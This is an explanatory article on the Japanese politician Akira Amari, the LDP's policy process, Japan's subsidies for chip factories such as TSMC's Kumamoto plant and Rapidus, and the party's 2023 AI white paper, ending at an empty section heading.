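# Akira Amari and the Liberal Democratic Party's generative AI strategy for Japan

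## Who is Akira Amari, and how does a party politician shape policy in Japan?

Akira Amari (甘利明, born 1949) is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. He sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), for four decades. He ran the economy ministry in the 2000s and was a senior economic minister under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe in the 2010s. From 2021 he led a campaign inside the LDP for public spending on semiconductors. His parliamentary career ended in October 2024, when he lost the election in his district in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo.

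Readers interested in Japanese AI policy mostly come across Amari's name in connection with those chips. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Training and running one takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) now treats AI and chips together. In *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性* (2025), a summary of its chip and digital strategy, METI wrote that AI has driven the growth of the chip market since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Through its GENIAC programme, the ministry also subsidises the computing costs of Japanese developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models at the core of generative AI. The first round, from February to August 2024, was meant to give the country a basic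 ability to build large language models, and more than 300 people gained experience of the work.

Amari had headed METI long before any of this, and he spent his last years in parliament on chips, so his work was bound to touch AI. The party's AI proposals themselves came from other people, the AI project team, in which Amari has no known post. (Shun-ichi Amari, the theorist of neural networks whose name also comes up in connection with Japanese AI, is a different person.)

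### A career in economic policy

Amari studied politics at Keio University and joined Sony in April 1972. In September 1974 he became secretary to his father, Tadashi Amari, a member of the lower house. He won a seat there in December 1983. He first ran for the New Liberal Club, a small party that had broken away from the LDP, and joined the LDP in 1986.

The official CV that the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published in 2006 shows that Amari focused on industry from early in his career. In 1989 he was parliamentary vice-minister of international trade and industry, in the ministry that later became METI, under two successive prime ministers. He became senior director of the lower house's commerce and industry committee in 1990, took charge of the LDP's trade and industry division in 1993, and chaired the parliamentary committee from 1995. His first cabinet post, minister of labour from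 July 1998 to October 1999, was somewhat outside this field. He returned to it as minister of economy, trade and industry from September 2006 to August 2008.

A month after leaving METI he became minister for regulatory reform. The LDP then lost the 2009 election, and for three years Amari held only party posts. *Akira AMARI*, a later CV from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, lists posts from those years in energy, public relations and economic policy, and in September 2012 the chair of the Policy Research Council, the LDP's main policy body. When the party returned to power that December, Abe gave him a new cabinet post as minister in charge of economic revitalisation, and also made him responsible for economic and fiscal policy and the reform of social security and tax.

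He resigned from that post in January 2016, after a construction company employee said he had paid Amari's side for help in a compensation dispute with the Urban Renaissance Agency, a public development body. Amari admitted receiving money but denied using his influence for the company, according to *甘利明（自民）が都市再生機構との補償交渉を抱える建設会社から現金を受け取った*, an entry on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a citizen-run Japanese site that is critical of him and cites newspaper reports. On 31 May 2016 Tokyo prosecutors decided not to indict Amari or two former secretaries, citing insufficient evidence, and in July a citizens' review panel upheld the decision on Amari.

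He never sat in a cabinet again, and his later influence on chip policy, and so on AI, came from positions in the party. He ran its election strategy committee in 2018–2019 and chaired its tax commission from 2019 to 2021. On 1 October 2021 the new party president, Fumio Kishida, made him secretary-general, who runs the party's organisation from day to day. Amari lost his single-seat district in the general election at the end of that month. He kept a place in the lower house through the party's proportional list, but stepped down as secretary-general in early November.

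In October 2024 Amari, then 75, lost Kanagawa's 20th district to Sayuri Otsuka of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, who had campaigned for more support for childcare and nursing care. Unlike three years earlier, he had no list seat to fall back on. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the chip industry had lost one of its biggest advocates in parliament as concern grew over how much public money the industry was receiving.

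### From a project team to the cabinet

Policy proposals from the LDP have no legal force, but ministries take them seriously. Following a proposal as it moves up the hierarchy helps explain why.

A proposal usually starts with a project team, a group of members of parliament assigned to a subject. They question officials, companies and academics, then write a draft and send it to the team's parent body, which for AI is the LDP Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, or digital headquarters. The draft then goes to the Policy Research Council, whose divisions roughly match the ministries. Important proposals also go to the General Council, the party's standing decision-making body. The sponsors then take the finished text to the prime minister or the minister concerned.

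Ministers do not have to act on a party proposal, but one that arrives in spring is in time to influence the budget. The government can use the proposal's wording in its main statement of economic policy, issued around June. Ministries can then cite that wording to support their budget requests at the end of August. The cabinet approves a draft budget in late December, and the Diet then votes on it.

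The party has more power when the government needs its approval for a bill. Since the 1960s, LDP cabinets have not normally sent a bill to the Diet until the relevant party division, the Policy Research Council and the General Council have all approved it, and the General Council by custom decides unanimously. Officials drafting a bill therefore have good reason to find out early what the senior party members in that field want. Much of the influence of a politician like Amari comes from this. He does not need to give orders, because the officials know that their bill will need approval from him or his colleagues.

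The policy process may end in budget spending or in rules, which can be hard law or soft law. Hard law is binding legislation, which needs the Diet's vote and so goes through the whole party review. Soft law is guidance, such as guidelines for companies that develop or use AI. A ministry can issue or revise it quickly without asking the Diet, which is attractive for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

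At the top, the party and the government overlap heavily. The prime minister is normally the LDP's president. The Cabinet Secretariat's *政府与党政策懇談会 名簿*, the July 2026 member list of a policy council that joins the government with the ruling parties, includes seven government members, among them Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and the finance minister, and fifteen party politicians. Eight of the politicians are from the Japan Innovation Party, the LDP's coalition partner, and seven are from the LDP. The LDP's group includes its secretary-general and the chairs of the Policy Research Council, the General Council and the election strategy committee. Amari has held three of those four posts, and he has also been minister for economic and fiscal policy, one of the government posts on the list.

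The party posts are political prizes as well as jobs. When Takaichi formed her team in October 2025, she put Takayuki Kobayashi in charge of the Policy Research Council three days after he had run against her for the leadership (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Launches New LDP Leadership Team*, 2025).

Some proposals can also bypass the lower levels of the party. In the newsletter *日本列島を、強く豊かに。* (2026), the LDP lawmaker Yoshitaka Shindo describes serving as acting head of the party's Japan Growth Strategy Headquarters and proposing that the budget rise with wages and prices. The headquarters answers directly to the party president, so its proposals go straight to the person who, as prime minister, chairs the cabinet. The newsletter also shows that many outside demands enter through the party. Shindo also headed the organisation that looks after about a million party members and 555 friendly associations,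 and companies and groups visited daily with requests about budgets and taxes.

This process works smoothly only while the LDP can win votes in the Diet. The party and its partner at the time, Komeito, lost their lower-house majority in the election that unseated Amari, and at the start of 2026 Shindo still described the LDP as lacking a majority in either house. Until Takaichi won a sweeping victory in a snap election that February, approval by the party's councils could get a bill to the Diet, but the government then had to bargain for opposition votes.

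### Leagues, and influence without a ministry

A lawmakers' league (議員連盟) is a voluntary group of members of parliament who press for one cause. It is not part of this sequence of approvals, so it cannot hold up a bill as the Policy Research Council can. It chooses its own chair, and its resolutions bind neither the party nor the government.

Amari launched the LDP's league for semiconductor strategy in May 2021 with Taro Aso and Abe, by then a former prime minister, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will the new Prime Minister continue Kishida's carefully crafted dream*. (The newspaper calls Amari secretary-general at that date, but he did not take the post until October.) Aso was finance minister at the time, and Amari chaired the tax commission, a powerful formal body whose members settle the LDP's position on each year's tax changes, which the government generally follows. The league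 had no formal power, so its influence depended largely on its founders, who had plenty of power themselves. A METI official who wanted money for chip factories would have found it useful to have the finance minister among the sponsors.

Amari's long specialisation must also have helped. He had first worked in the industry ministry in 1989 and had run it for two years, and many of the officials who were in mid-career under him would have reached its upper ranks by 2021. Ministers in Japan often move on after a year or two, so a backbencher who has followed one ministry for thirty years may well know its programmes better than the minister does.

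According to Bloomberg, Amari and Yoshihiro Seki, the league's secretary general, were the main people behind a campaign that led to roughly ¥4 trillion (about $26 billion) in subsidies for chip factories. As much as ¥920 billion of that was for Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in Japan. Amari did not head a ministry in any of those years. An interview with him in The Japan Times (2024) describes a group of like-minded lawmakers who set out to "persuade the government", which seems a fair description of what a league can do.

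The episode also shows the limits of the evidence for Amari's influence. Cabinets proposed the money and the Diet approved it. Bloomberg called Amari "a key architect", a journalist's judgement that Seki shares, but nobody can measure a league's part in a budget because it leaves no vote or signature there. The episode does establish that a politician outside the cabinet could lead a spending campaign on this scale and see most of what he asked for become government policy.

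### After the 2024 defeat

The league replaced Amari as chair within weeks of the election. In November, The Japan Times (2024) reported that his successor was Daishiro Yamagiwa, another former economic revitalisation minister. Funding continued after Amari left. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, had just pledged more than ¥10 trillion of new public support for chips and AI combined, over twice what the campaign had won until then. By that point, the policy seems to have had enough government backing to continue without its best-known advocate in parliament.

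When The Japan Times republished its interview in December 2024, it introduced Amari as the league's founder and honorary chairperson. He still held the honorary title in September 2025, when Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, gave him a medal in Taipei for his work on chip cooperation, including his help in setting up a factory in Kumamoto for Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. SEAJ's *Semicon Taiwan 2025* (2025), a trip report in the journal of Japan's chip-equipment association, describes the ceremony.

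Amari's position as honorary chair of a voluntary group gives him no formal authority, and no government or advisory appointment since his defeat is on public record. He has still had an audience, much of it in Taiwan. In March 2025 he spoke at a technology forum in Taipei, where he called for a stronger chip alliance between Japan and Taiwan. TVBS News' *Former Japanese minister praises TSMC, warns of AI risks* (2025), which covered the speech, is one of the few reports to connect him with AI by name. A year later, shortly after Takaichi's election victory, he told a Taiwanese newspaper that for Japan chips were "an industrial policy concerning national survival". The Taipei Times (2026), which carried the interview in English, introduced him only as a former minister.

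## How did Amari's work on economic security and chips bear on AI?

Amari's chip campaign grew out of his earlier work on economic security, the effort to protect a country from economic pressure by securing its supplies, infrastructure and key technologies. In June 2020 the LDP set up a Strategic Headquarters on the Creation of a New International Order (新国際秩序創造戦略本部) within its Policy Research Council, and Amari chaired its discussions. He signed an article as chair in *月刊経団連* (2020), the magazine of the business federation Keidanren. He wrote that countries had negotiated the world order after 1945 but a dominant power would dictate the one after Covid, and that Japan had to make the world feel that Japan was indispensable.

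The headquarters published its main proposal on 16 December 2020. Akihiko Tanaka, who interviewed Amari for the journal *外交* (2021), credited him with putting together it and a follow-up in May 2021.

### Two aims and a law

The Liberal Democratic Party's *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan's "Economic Security Strategy"* (2020) defined economic security as "ensuring Japan's independence, survival, and prosperity from an economic perspective". It set two aims. Strategic autonomy (戦略的自律性) means keeping daily life and the economy running in any circumstances without depending too heavily on other countries. Strategic indispensability (戦略的不可欠性) means increasing the number of industries in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan. Amari told Tanaka more bluntly that Japan should get rid of its own chokepoints and get hold of the other side's.

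Amari used chips to illustrate both autonomy and indispensability. If Japan bought all its main chips from abroad, a foreign government could do great damage by stopping the supply, so autonomy required some production at home. Indispensability was already within reach in chipmaking equipment and materials. Japan made only about 9% of the world's chips, but its companies led the world in some of the machines and materials that all chip factories need. Amari wanted more production in Japan partly to keep those suppliers competitive. He thought indispensability was the harder aim, because a country can find its weak points through careful research but needs more than research to create products that others have to buy.

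The proposal's sixteen priority areas ranged from energy and food to land sales and infectious diseases, and none had chips or AI in its title. The party asked the government for a full economic security strategy, and by mid-2021 Amari was telling Tanaka he wanted a comprehensive law in the 2022 session of the Diet. The Economic Security Promotion Act followed that year. The Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), in preparing it, organized the government's plans under much the same aims, autonomy and indispensability, and chose four areas for legislation: supply chains, core infrastructure, joint public and private work on advanced technology, and secrecy for sensitive patents. In January 2026 the government's expert panel on economic security law was still reviewing the Act under headings such as critical supplies, infrastructure and technology development.

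The wording and timing closely fit Amari's account, but officials had already started their own work. The National Security Secretariat, which advises the prime minister, opened an economic unit in April 2020, two months before the party's headquarters existed. Amari himself called the unit's opening a turning point.

The Act is connected fairly directly to AI through the fund for its work on critical supplies, which covers cloud computing as well as chips. METI listed compute among the fund's uses in its breakdown of the extra budget for fiscal 2023. Amari's economic security work therefore helped create a channel for buying AI compute, though he had argued for that work on other grounds.

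### The campaign for chip subsidies

When Amari spoke to Tanaka in 2021, soon after launching the semiconductor league, he based his case for chips on the digital transformation of society and did not mention AI. He argued that companies, cities and governments were coming to depend on data, which depended on chips, and that spyware hidden in a chip could harm anything from a business to the armed forces.

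Amari was also rather cautious about the chip industry. He said a market leader could disappear within a few years, and that a change of technique, such as stacking circuits instead of shrinking them, might produce a new one. He considered even a good product worthless without demand, and he asked the government to keep studying the market. Demand is a useful standard for judging what the campaign later paid for.

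Amari also made this case in Taiwan. Lin's *Taiwan-Japan semiconductor forum draws attention with key Japanese politician giving keynote* reported his speech at a 2022 forum on chip technology and talent, held the same day President Biden attended a ceremony at TSMC's factory in Arizona.

The government had promised about half the cost of TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, on the island of Kyushu. In August 2023, Amari and Seki said that refusing to help with a second one was out of the question (The Japan Times, 2023). Amari considered a subsidy of about a third normal for such projects and called the support for the first factory unusually large. In September 2024 he told The Japan Times that data centres used so much electricity that power-saving chips had become a matter of survival. He called for chips a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the current size, and put his hopes in optical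 semiconductors from the telecoms company NTT. Those figures make little sense as transistor sizes. They resemble NTT's targets for its optical network, which are a hundredth of the power use and a two-hundredth of the delay, so he or the newspaper may have confused the two.

It was the government that explicitly claimed Japan needs its own chip factories for AI. In April 2023 the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told an interviewer that Japan had to produce chips domestically to excel in AI and self-driving cars, according to the Taipei Times.

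The roughly ¥4 trillion that Bloomberg credited to the campaign matches METI's figures for three extra budgets: ¥774 billion in fiscal 2021, ¥1.30 trillion in fiscal 2022 and ¥1.99 trillion in fiscal 2023. Bloomberg described the money as subsidies for chip factories, but the 2023 sum also covered research, materials, help with chip design and some compute.

The two best-known recipients are TSMC and Rapidus, whose plants are for very different chips. TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, which it owns with Sony and Denso as minority partners, makes logic chips, which process data, in the 12- to 28-nanometre classes. Smaller numbers mean denser and more advanced circuits, though they no longer measure any particular part of the chip. METI agreed to pay up to ¥476 billion towards the plant and expected its customers to be mainly Japanese. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with money from Toyota, Sony, NTT,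 SoftBank and four other companies, is building a plant in Hokkaido for 2-nanometre chips, close to the most advanced that anyone sells. Like TSMC, it is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies.

### Do chip factories give Japan AI capacity?

Nishimura's claim holds only if the factories make chips that AI developers need, and if production in Japan supplies Japanese developers better than buying processors abroad would.

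TSMC's first plant does not meet the first condition for large models. Leading AI processors use 5-nanometre-class or smaller processes, which are well beyond what that plant offers. Its chips are useful for cars and industrial equipment, and so for economic security, but are not suitable for training large language models. TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan to meet demand from AI, AP reported. Rapidus's process should also be advanced enough, but the company does not now expect to mass-produce chips for AI data centres before April 2028.

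The ministers' argument seems weakest to me on the second condition, because a foundry does not own the designs or decide who gets the finished chips. An American company that has an AI processor made in Hokkaido can ship it to a data centre in Texas. In a draft roadmap, METI (April 2026) wrote that the United States is strong in chip design and Taiwan in manufacturing, while Japan's strengths are in equipment and materials. It called Japan's shortage of chip designers urgent. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said the company was talking to more than 60 potential customers, most of them foreign, and that many wanted chips for AI or high-performance computing. A factory in Japan therefore does little to supply Japanese AI developers unless Japanese companies also design processors or buy the ones made there.

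Buying finished processors is much quicker and cheaper than funding Rapidus to make them. METI's GENIAC programme was already paying for developers' compute in February 2024, when Rapidus had no product to sell. The fiscal 2023 extra budget provided ¥575 billion for compute, power chips, materials, equipment and electronic parts combined. Even if all of that had gone on compute, it would have been less than a quarter of the ¥2.6 trillion that the state had provided to Rapidus by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). If the aim is for Japanese companies to train models in the next few years, compute subsidies are the more direct way to spend money.

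The case for factories is stronger if they are treated as insurance. A data centre in Japan full of imported processors still depends on American designers and, mostly, on Taiwanese factories. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, Japan could keep using the machines it had but would struggle to replace or add to them. An advanced factory in Hokkaido would then be very valuable, if it had suitable designs and could still get supplies. The state holds a golden share in Rapidus, which lets it veto important decisions, but METI's criteria for using it concern votes at shareholders' meetings and do not give Japanese buyers a claim on the chips.

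Amari's other aim, indispensability, could also justify the factory. Foreign AI companies that relied on Rapidus would have a reason to care about Japan's security. But this would only hold if they had no good alternative, and TSMC and Samsung both offer or plan 2-nanometre production. Rapidus could become a welcome extra supplier without becoming indispensable. Japan already has a stronger position in the equipment and materials that all three companies need.

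METI says the parts should develop together. In a December 2024 briefing, it drew them as layers, with advanced chips at the bottom, then compute, foundation models and AI services. Data and design requirements from the services would go back to the chipmakers. This is a reasonable plan for connecting factories with AI, and it addresses the link missing from Nishimura's version. It also means the factories' value for Japanese AI depends on companies that have yet to design the chips or build the services.

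### Taxpayers' money and commercial risk

In February 2025 Kotaro Tatsumi (辰巳孝太郎), a Communist member of the lower house who opposed the subsidies, gave its budget committee a handout showing ¥5.8 trillion of state money going into chip funds over seven years. The funds still held ¥3.4 trillion in fiscal 2023. TSMC could receive up to ¥1.2 trillion for its Japanese plants and Rapidus ¥920 billion. Tatsumi had written "more to come?" next to the Rapidus figure, and the state's money for the company has since almost tripled. The handout also listed the members of METI's strategy council for chips and digital industry, whose chair, Tetsuro Higashi, later co-founded Rapidus.

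Amari's remark that a third is normal for such projects addresses complaints about the price of a factory, but not whether Japan should pay for one. The government argues more fully that the spending will attract private money and help the regions. When it adopted its support plan for AI and chips in November 2024, it forecast more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years and about ¥160 trillion in wider economic effects. Because the government was seeking the money when it made these forecasts, actual private investment is better evidence. By February 2026, 32 private investors had put ¥168 billion into Rapidus, more than the ¥130 billion the government had expected, although the state has still paid for most of the project.

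The government has also accepted little voting power in return for its money. Its first ¥100 billion of shares in Rapidus gave it 11.5% of the votes. Later investments could raise its share of the capital to about 60%, but private shareholders would normally keep more than 80% of the votes. Rapidus's finance chief said this would let the company act with the speed of a private company. If Rapidus faced insolvency, fraud or a similar crisis, the state could convert its non-voting shares and take at least two-thirds of the votes, but much of the money might already be gone.

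The commercial objection is harder to answer. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, noted in July that Rapidus still had no customer committed to buying in volume. In November 2025 the company had raised its estimate of the money it would need from about ¥5 trillion to ¥7 trillion, as Kyodo News reported in *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Higashi, now its chairman, acknowledged in Hiyama's *Rapidus 'last opportunity' to put Japan back on global chip map* that Japan was more than a decade behind.

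When reporters raised the risk in November 2024, Seki replied, "We have to make it succeed and win no matter what," arguing that chips could become a chokepoint for future industries, according to Bloomberg's *Japan's LDP Names Former Minister Yamagiwa as Chip Czar*. The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, used similar language in 2026. Their argument explains why they want Rapidus to succeed but gives no reason to think it will, and it could make a failing project very hard to stop. Amari set a higher standard in 2021 with his remark about products without demand.

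The business case for Rapidus is that it might attract customers TSMC has no room for, especially if it can deliver quickly. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and METI noted reports that TSMC's existing factories were fully booked for 2026. Rapidus plans to process silicon wafers one at a time, which it says will get small orders to customers faster. But TSMC reportedly plans three more 2-nanometre factories in Taiwan, and Samsung may more than double the planned output of its plant in Texas, so the shortage may have eased by the time Rapidus is ready.

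### The policy after Amari

When Yamagiwa took over the league in November 2024, the government was preparing a much larger programme. He was not an obvious choice to promote it to the public, because he had resigned from the cabinet in 2022 over alleged ties to the Unification Church, a controversial religious group. His website says he has cut those ties.

Ishiba pledged more than ¥10 trillion for "AI and chips" through fiscal 2030. In the draft that Bloomberg saw, about ¥6 trillion was for developing next-generation chips and mass-producing power chips, which control electricity in cars and other machines. At least ¥4 trillion was for investments and loan guarantees, some of which the state might get back. Officials planned to raise money from sources including special bonds, unused funds and the sale of shares in a state-owned bank. Bloomberg's breakdown had no separate sum for AI models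 or data centres.

Under Takaichi, the government has tried to plan AI and chips together. In February 2026 it set up a joint working group on them, whose members include Koike and AI researchers and executives. Takaichi told the lower house that month that investment in each would create demand for the other. In April, the group's draft roadmap set targets for annual sales of chips made in Japan of ¥15 trillion by 2030 and ¥40 trillion by 2040. Companies producing chips in Japan sold about ¥5 trillion worth in 2020, by METI's count.

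In the draft, METI wrote that it had so far concentrated on advanced chips for data centres. It now wanted companies to start from what a robot, car or factory machine needs and design the chips to fit, an approach it calls "System to Silicon". Japan has long experience with sensors and industrial controls, and this approach makes better use of that experience than competing to train the largest models would. The investment amounts were still blank in April. In July the government adopted a growth strategy with a goal of ¥370 trillion in public and private investment across 17 industries by fiscal 2040.

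In November Bloomberg reported that Rapidus faced delays with SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, and Jiji Press reported that production would slip into fiscal 2028 because too few of the chips worked. According to FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), Akazawa rejected the reports and insisted that the original plan was on course. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, explained that the company had made working transistors but was finding it much harder to combine them into memory cells.

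On 3 December Rapidus confirmed part of the delay. Some chips will still go into production by March 2028, but others must wait until the following fiscal year or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), which cited Reuters. The company attributed the delay to AI, which has led potential customers to want more from their chips. According to a report in the business newspaper Nikkei, summarised by Global Times (2026), Rapidus had planned two process design kits, the sets of technical rules customers need to design chips for a particular factory. The kit for cars and robots is still on schedule, but the one for AI data centres is late because its more complex circuits need substantial changes. Nikkei also reported continuing problems with memory cells and stable production, and expected Rapidus to need time to raise the share of usable chips even after production starts.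 TSMC had been making 2-nanometre chips steadily for Apple since the summer.

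## What did the party's 2023 AI white paper propose, and what was Amari's part in it?

While Amari and the semiconductor league were raising money for chip factories, another LDP group, the AI project team of the party's digital headquarters, considered policy on AI models. The team held its first hearing on 3 February 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a draft white paper by 30 March, and the final version followed in April.

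The digital headquarters goes back to a 2001 party committee and has published its proposals every year since 2010. Its best-known success was the Digital Agency, which the party proposed in June 2020 and the government opened in September 2021. For its 2023 proposals, the headquarters set up its first project teams, five in all, including the one on AI.

*デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023), that year's volume in the series, names the people in charge. Takuya Hirai, a former digital minister, headed the headquarters. Masaaki Taira, one of his three acting heads, chaired the AI team. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer by training, ran its day-to-day work as executive director. Taira and Shiozaki held the same posts in a sister team on web3 (internet services built on blockchains). A party notice of May 2023, copied online as *AI web3 White Paper* (2023), lists Hirai and Taira in the same posts.

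### Seven hearings and a draft

The team held seven hearings in seven weeks. At the first, the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency described existing policy. At the second, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, predicted that large language models would affect almost all white-collar work. Later speakers included the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, the image-generator developer Stability AI, and Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory. On 17 March, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary explained ChatGPT and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Most of the speakers built, sold or studied AI, and the list included no trade unions, consumer groups or artists' organisations.

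Outsiders also helped write the paper. The team's working group consisted of four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant, and the team thanked the group for much help with the issues and the drafting. One of the lawyers, Hiroyuki Sanbe, had spoken at the first hearing. On the day the draft came out, his firm announced it in the notice *AI White Paper* (2023), which said the draft included recommendations from his group. The draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), went online with its cover still marked "strictly confidential".

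Less than two weeks later, on 10 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Prime Minister Kishida in Tokyo, as ANI's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use* (2023) reported. OpenAI said it planned to open an office in Japan. At the time, people were worried about how ChatGPT collected personal data and how it would affect schoolwork, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ChatGPT Founder Considers Expansion into Japan*.

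The visit cannot have had much effect on the white paper, because the recommendations in the April summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), are nearly the same as those in the March draft. In March the team wanted the government to give model developers suitable data in Japanese, and in one of the few changes, it widened this in April to data about Japan.

### A new strategy that starts from foreign models

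The white paper has five parts. In the first, the party argues for a new national AI strategy, mainly on the grounds that Japan was falling behind. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, Chinese authors had submitted 45% of the previous year's papers, American authors 21% and Japanese authors 1.5%. About 21% of Japanese companies had introduced AI, compared with 44% of American companies. Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries for digital competitiveness in a Swiss business school's survey, and last for its use of data. The US government planned to spend $2.6 billion on computing and data for AI research, and Britain had announced £900 million for computing.

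The team had also found that the government did not intend to write an AI strategy for 2023, although Japan had adopted one in 2019 and updated it every year until 2022. Officials planned instead to cover AI in a single chapter of the general innovation strategy. The team asked for a full new strategy and a command centre for AI policy, with efforts large enough to give Japan an advantage over other countries. It did not say which office should take command or how much this would cost.

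The second part, on developing AI in Japan, is more modest than this ambition suggests, since it does not require Japan to catch up with OpenAI. Most of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model in the short term using only its own resources. The team therefore wanted companies and researchers to start with foreign models, build products on them and learn from the work. Meanwhile, the state would keep investing in basic research and young engineers so that the country could develop its own foundation models.

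A lack of data put Japan at a disadvantage even as a user of AI. Foreign image generators often drew Japanese subjects badly because their training data contained too little about the country. The team wanted the government to archive public data in a form that models could use, build collections of Japanese text and supply data about Japan to developers at home and abroad. This would help Japanese users of ChatGPT, but it would also give foreign companies data that might otherwise have given Japanese developers an advantage, a drawback the team did not discuss.

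The team cited research in which foundation models improved dramatically once training reached 10²² to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Few organisations in the world could provide that much computing power. A single training run might take months, and developers have to repeat runs as they experiment. The team concluded that Japanese companies and universities could hardly afford this on their own, and it proposed national computing infrastructure for them to share. This would follow the example of the AI Bridging Cloud, a system at the public research institute AIST.

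In the same list, the team recommended stronger support for the semiconductor industry, especially for high-performance chip design and research, to secure a stable supply of compute. This recommendation is the paper's only direct link to Amari's chip campaign.

### Officials and companies as users

In the third part, the team proposed that the state become an early customer for AI. Ministries would immediately start pilot projects that could show results quickly. The examples were ordinary office work: drafting ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, helping to write legislation, analysing statistics, taking minutes, checking application forms for mistakes and answering the public's questions about rules. A support team inside the government would collect good examples and help other offices copy them.

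The team also wanted cities to experiment. The Japanese government relaxes regulations in special zones, but a city applying to become a "super city" had to plan advanced services in about five fields and list beforehand the rules it wanted changed. The team thought AI projects were more likely to concentrate on one or two fields and to change over time, so it asked the government to make the scheme more flexible.

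The fourth part, on business, is the thinnest. It recommends a quick study of how foundation models would affect each industry, help for start-ups, support for small companies moving to cloud computing, retraining for workers, and a chief digital officer in every company above a certain size. To show that Japanese companies lagged behind, the team cited a Boston Consulting Group survey from 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

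The team expected AI to speed up some jobs and move some workers into others, and it proposed retraining in response. It did not consider what would happen if Matsuo's prediction about white-collar work came true faster than people could retrain.

### Regulation, and the risks the team left out

The fifth part was the largest change from earlier policy. Since 2019 Japan had relied on soft law for AI and left any binding rules to the laws of particular fields, such as medicine and transport. The European Union was preparing a law that sorted AI uses into four levels of risk, members of the US Congress were discussing bills, and China already had binding rules. In the March draft the team warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if its rules differed too much from other countries' rules. The leading models were mostly American or European, and AI services crossed borders. The team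 expected the risks of a completely separate approach to outweigh the benefits eventually.

It grouped the serious risks under three headings:

- **Human rights, health and safety:** crime, surveillance of citizens, invasion of privacy, and products that exploit children or disabled people.
- **National security:** military use, cyberattacks, disinformation, leaks of data and technology, and foreign AI products with hidden spying functions.
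- **Democracy:** foreign interference in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of AI-written comments on bills.

The team asked the government to study measures in these areas, "including legal regulation". The request was cautious, as the team drafted no bill and proposed no regulator. It thought legislation would always leave gaps as AI developed, so ministries would still need guidelines and technical standards that they could revise quickly. In the same part, it also wanted fewer rules in some areas. It asked the government to speed up the procedures for companies to test new services under relaxed regulations, and to remove old requirements for paper documents and in-person inspections. It also suggested guidelines on copyright and wanted schools to have a policy on ChatGPT as soon as possible.

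Neither the draft nor the April summary mentions that people might lose control of an AI system. The team discussed faults in the models, such as bias and plausible falsehoods, but nearly all the dangers under its three headings come from people who misuse AI or from hostile states. The idea of losing control was fairly well known at the time. In May, Ichikawa (市川, 2023) noted in *第四次 AIブーム（ChatGPT）による世界の AIガバナンス制度の進化* that public unease about artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, was growing again. A law based on the team's three headings would mostly regulate how people use AI, and would give the government little reason to test how a powerful model behaves before its release.

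### Amari's place in the digital headquarters

Amari was supreme adviser (最高顧問) of the digital headquarters, the organisation above the AI team. His name comes first in the list of officers dated 16 February 2023 in *デジタル・ニッポン2023*. The AI team's own list, from three weeks earlier, does not include him, and the March draft does not name him among the people who spoke to the team or helped with the writing. Parties usually give such titles to senior politicians, and the role need not involve work on particular proposals. This evidence is not enough to credit the white paper to Amari. It is unclear whether he met Altman that April.

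His title did reflect earlier work on digital policy, as he chaired the headquarters in the winter of 2020–21, when it was planning the Digital Agency. Slides on the website of the LDP lawmaker Taro Yamada, taroyamada.jp (2022), list two sets of proposals and 27 meetings of the headquarters and its subcommittees between 19 October and 18 December 2020.

Amari explained his views in a roundtable published in the February 2021 issue of Keidanren's magazine, *月刊経団連*. He said Japan had worked hard for twenty years on "digitalisation that doesn't connect". Each office had bought its own computers without an overall design, and the pandemic had revealed that ministries could not even hold video meetings with one another. He was willing to throw away all the old systems, even those only a year old. Before taking the post, he had checked with the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, that the new agency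 could give orders to other ministries on digital matters. He also said officials had frozen the ministries' requests for digital spending so that the agency's preparatory office could reassess them.

Amari came closest to discussing AI when he warned about data. He argued that whoever collected the most real data would win, which gave authoritarian states that ignored privacy an advantage. He said Japan should bring Europe and the United States together on a common standard for trustworthy data flows. This resembles his concern in economic security with who sets the rules. The AI team's data recommendations addressed a different problem, the shortage of Japanese material in foreign models.

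Yoshihiro Seki was a more direct personal link to the chip campaign, as he was both the semiconductor league's secretary general and a vice-chair of the AI team. If the league influenced the white paper's passage about chips, it probably did so through him. But the team left no record of who suggested the passage, and its members had just heard Kitano and Preferred Networks talk about compute, so they would have known that AI depends on chips without hearing it from the league.

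### From the party to the government

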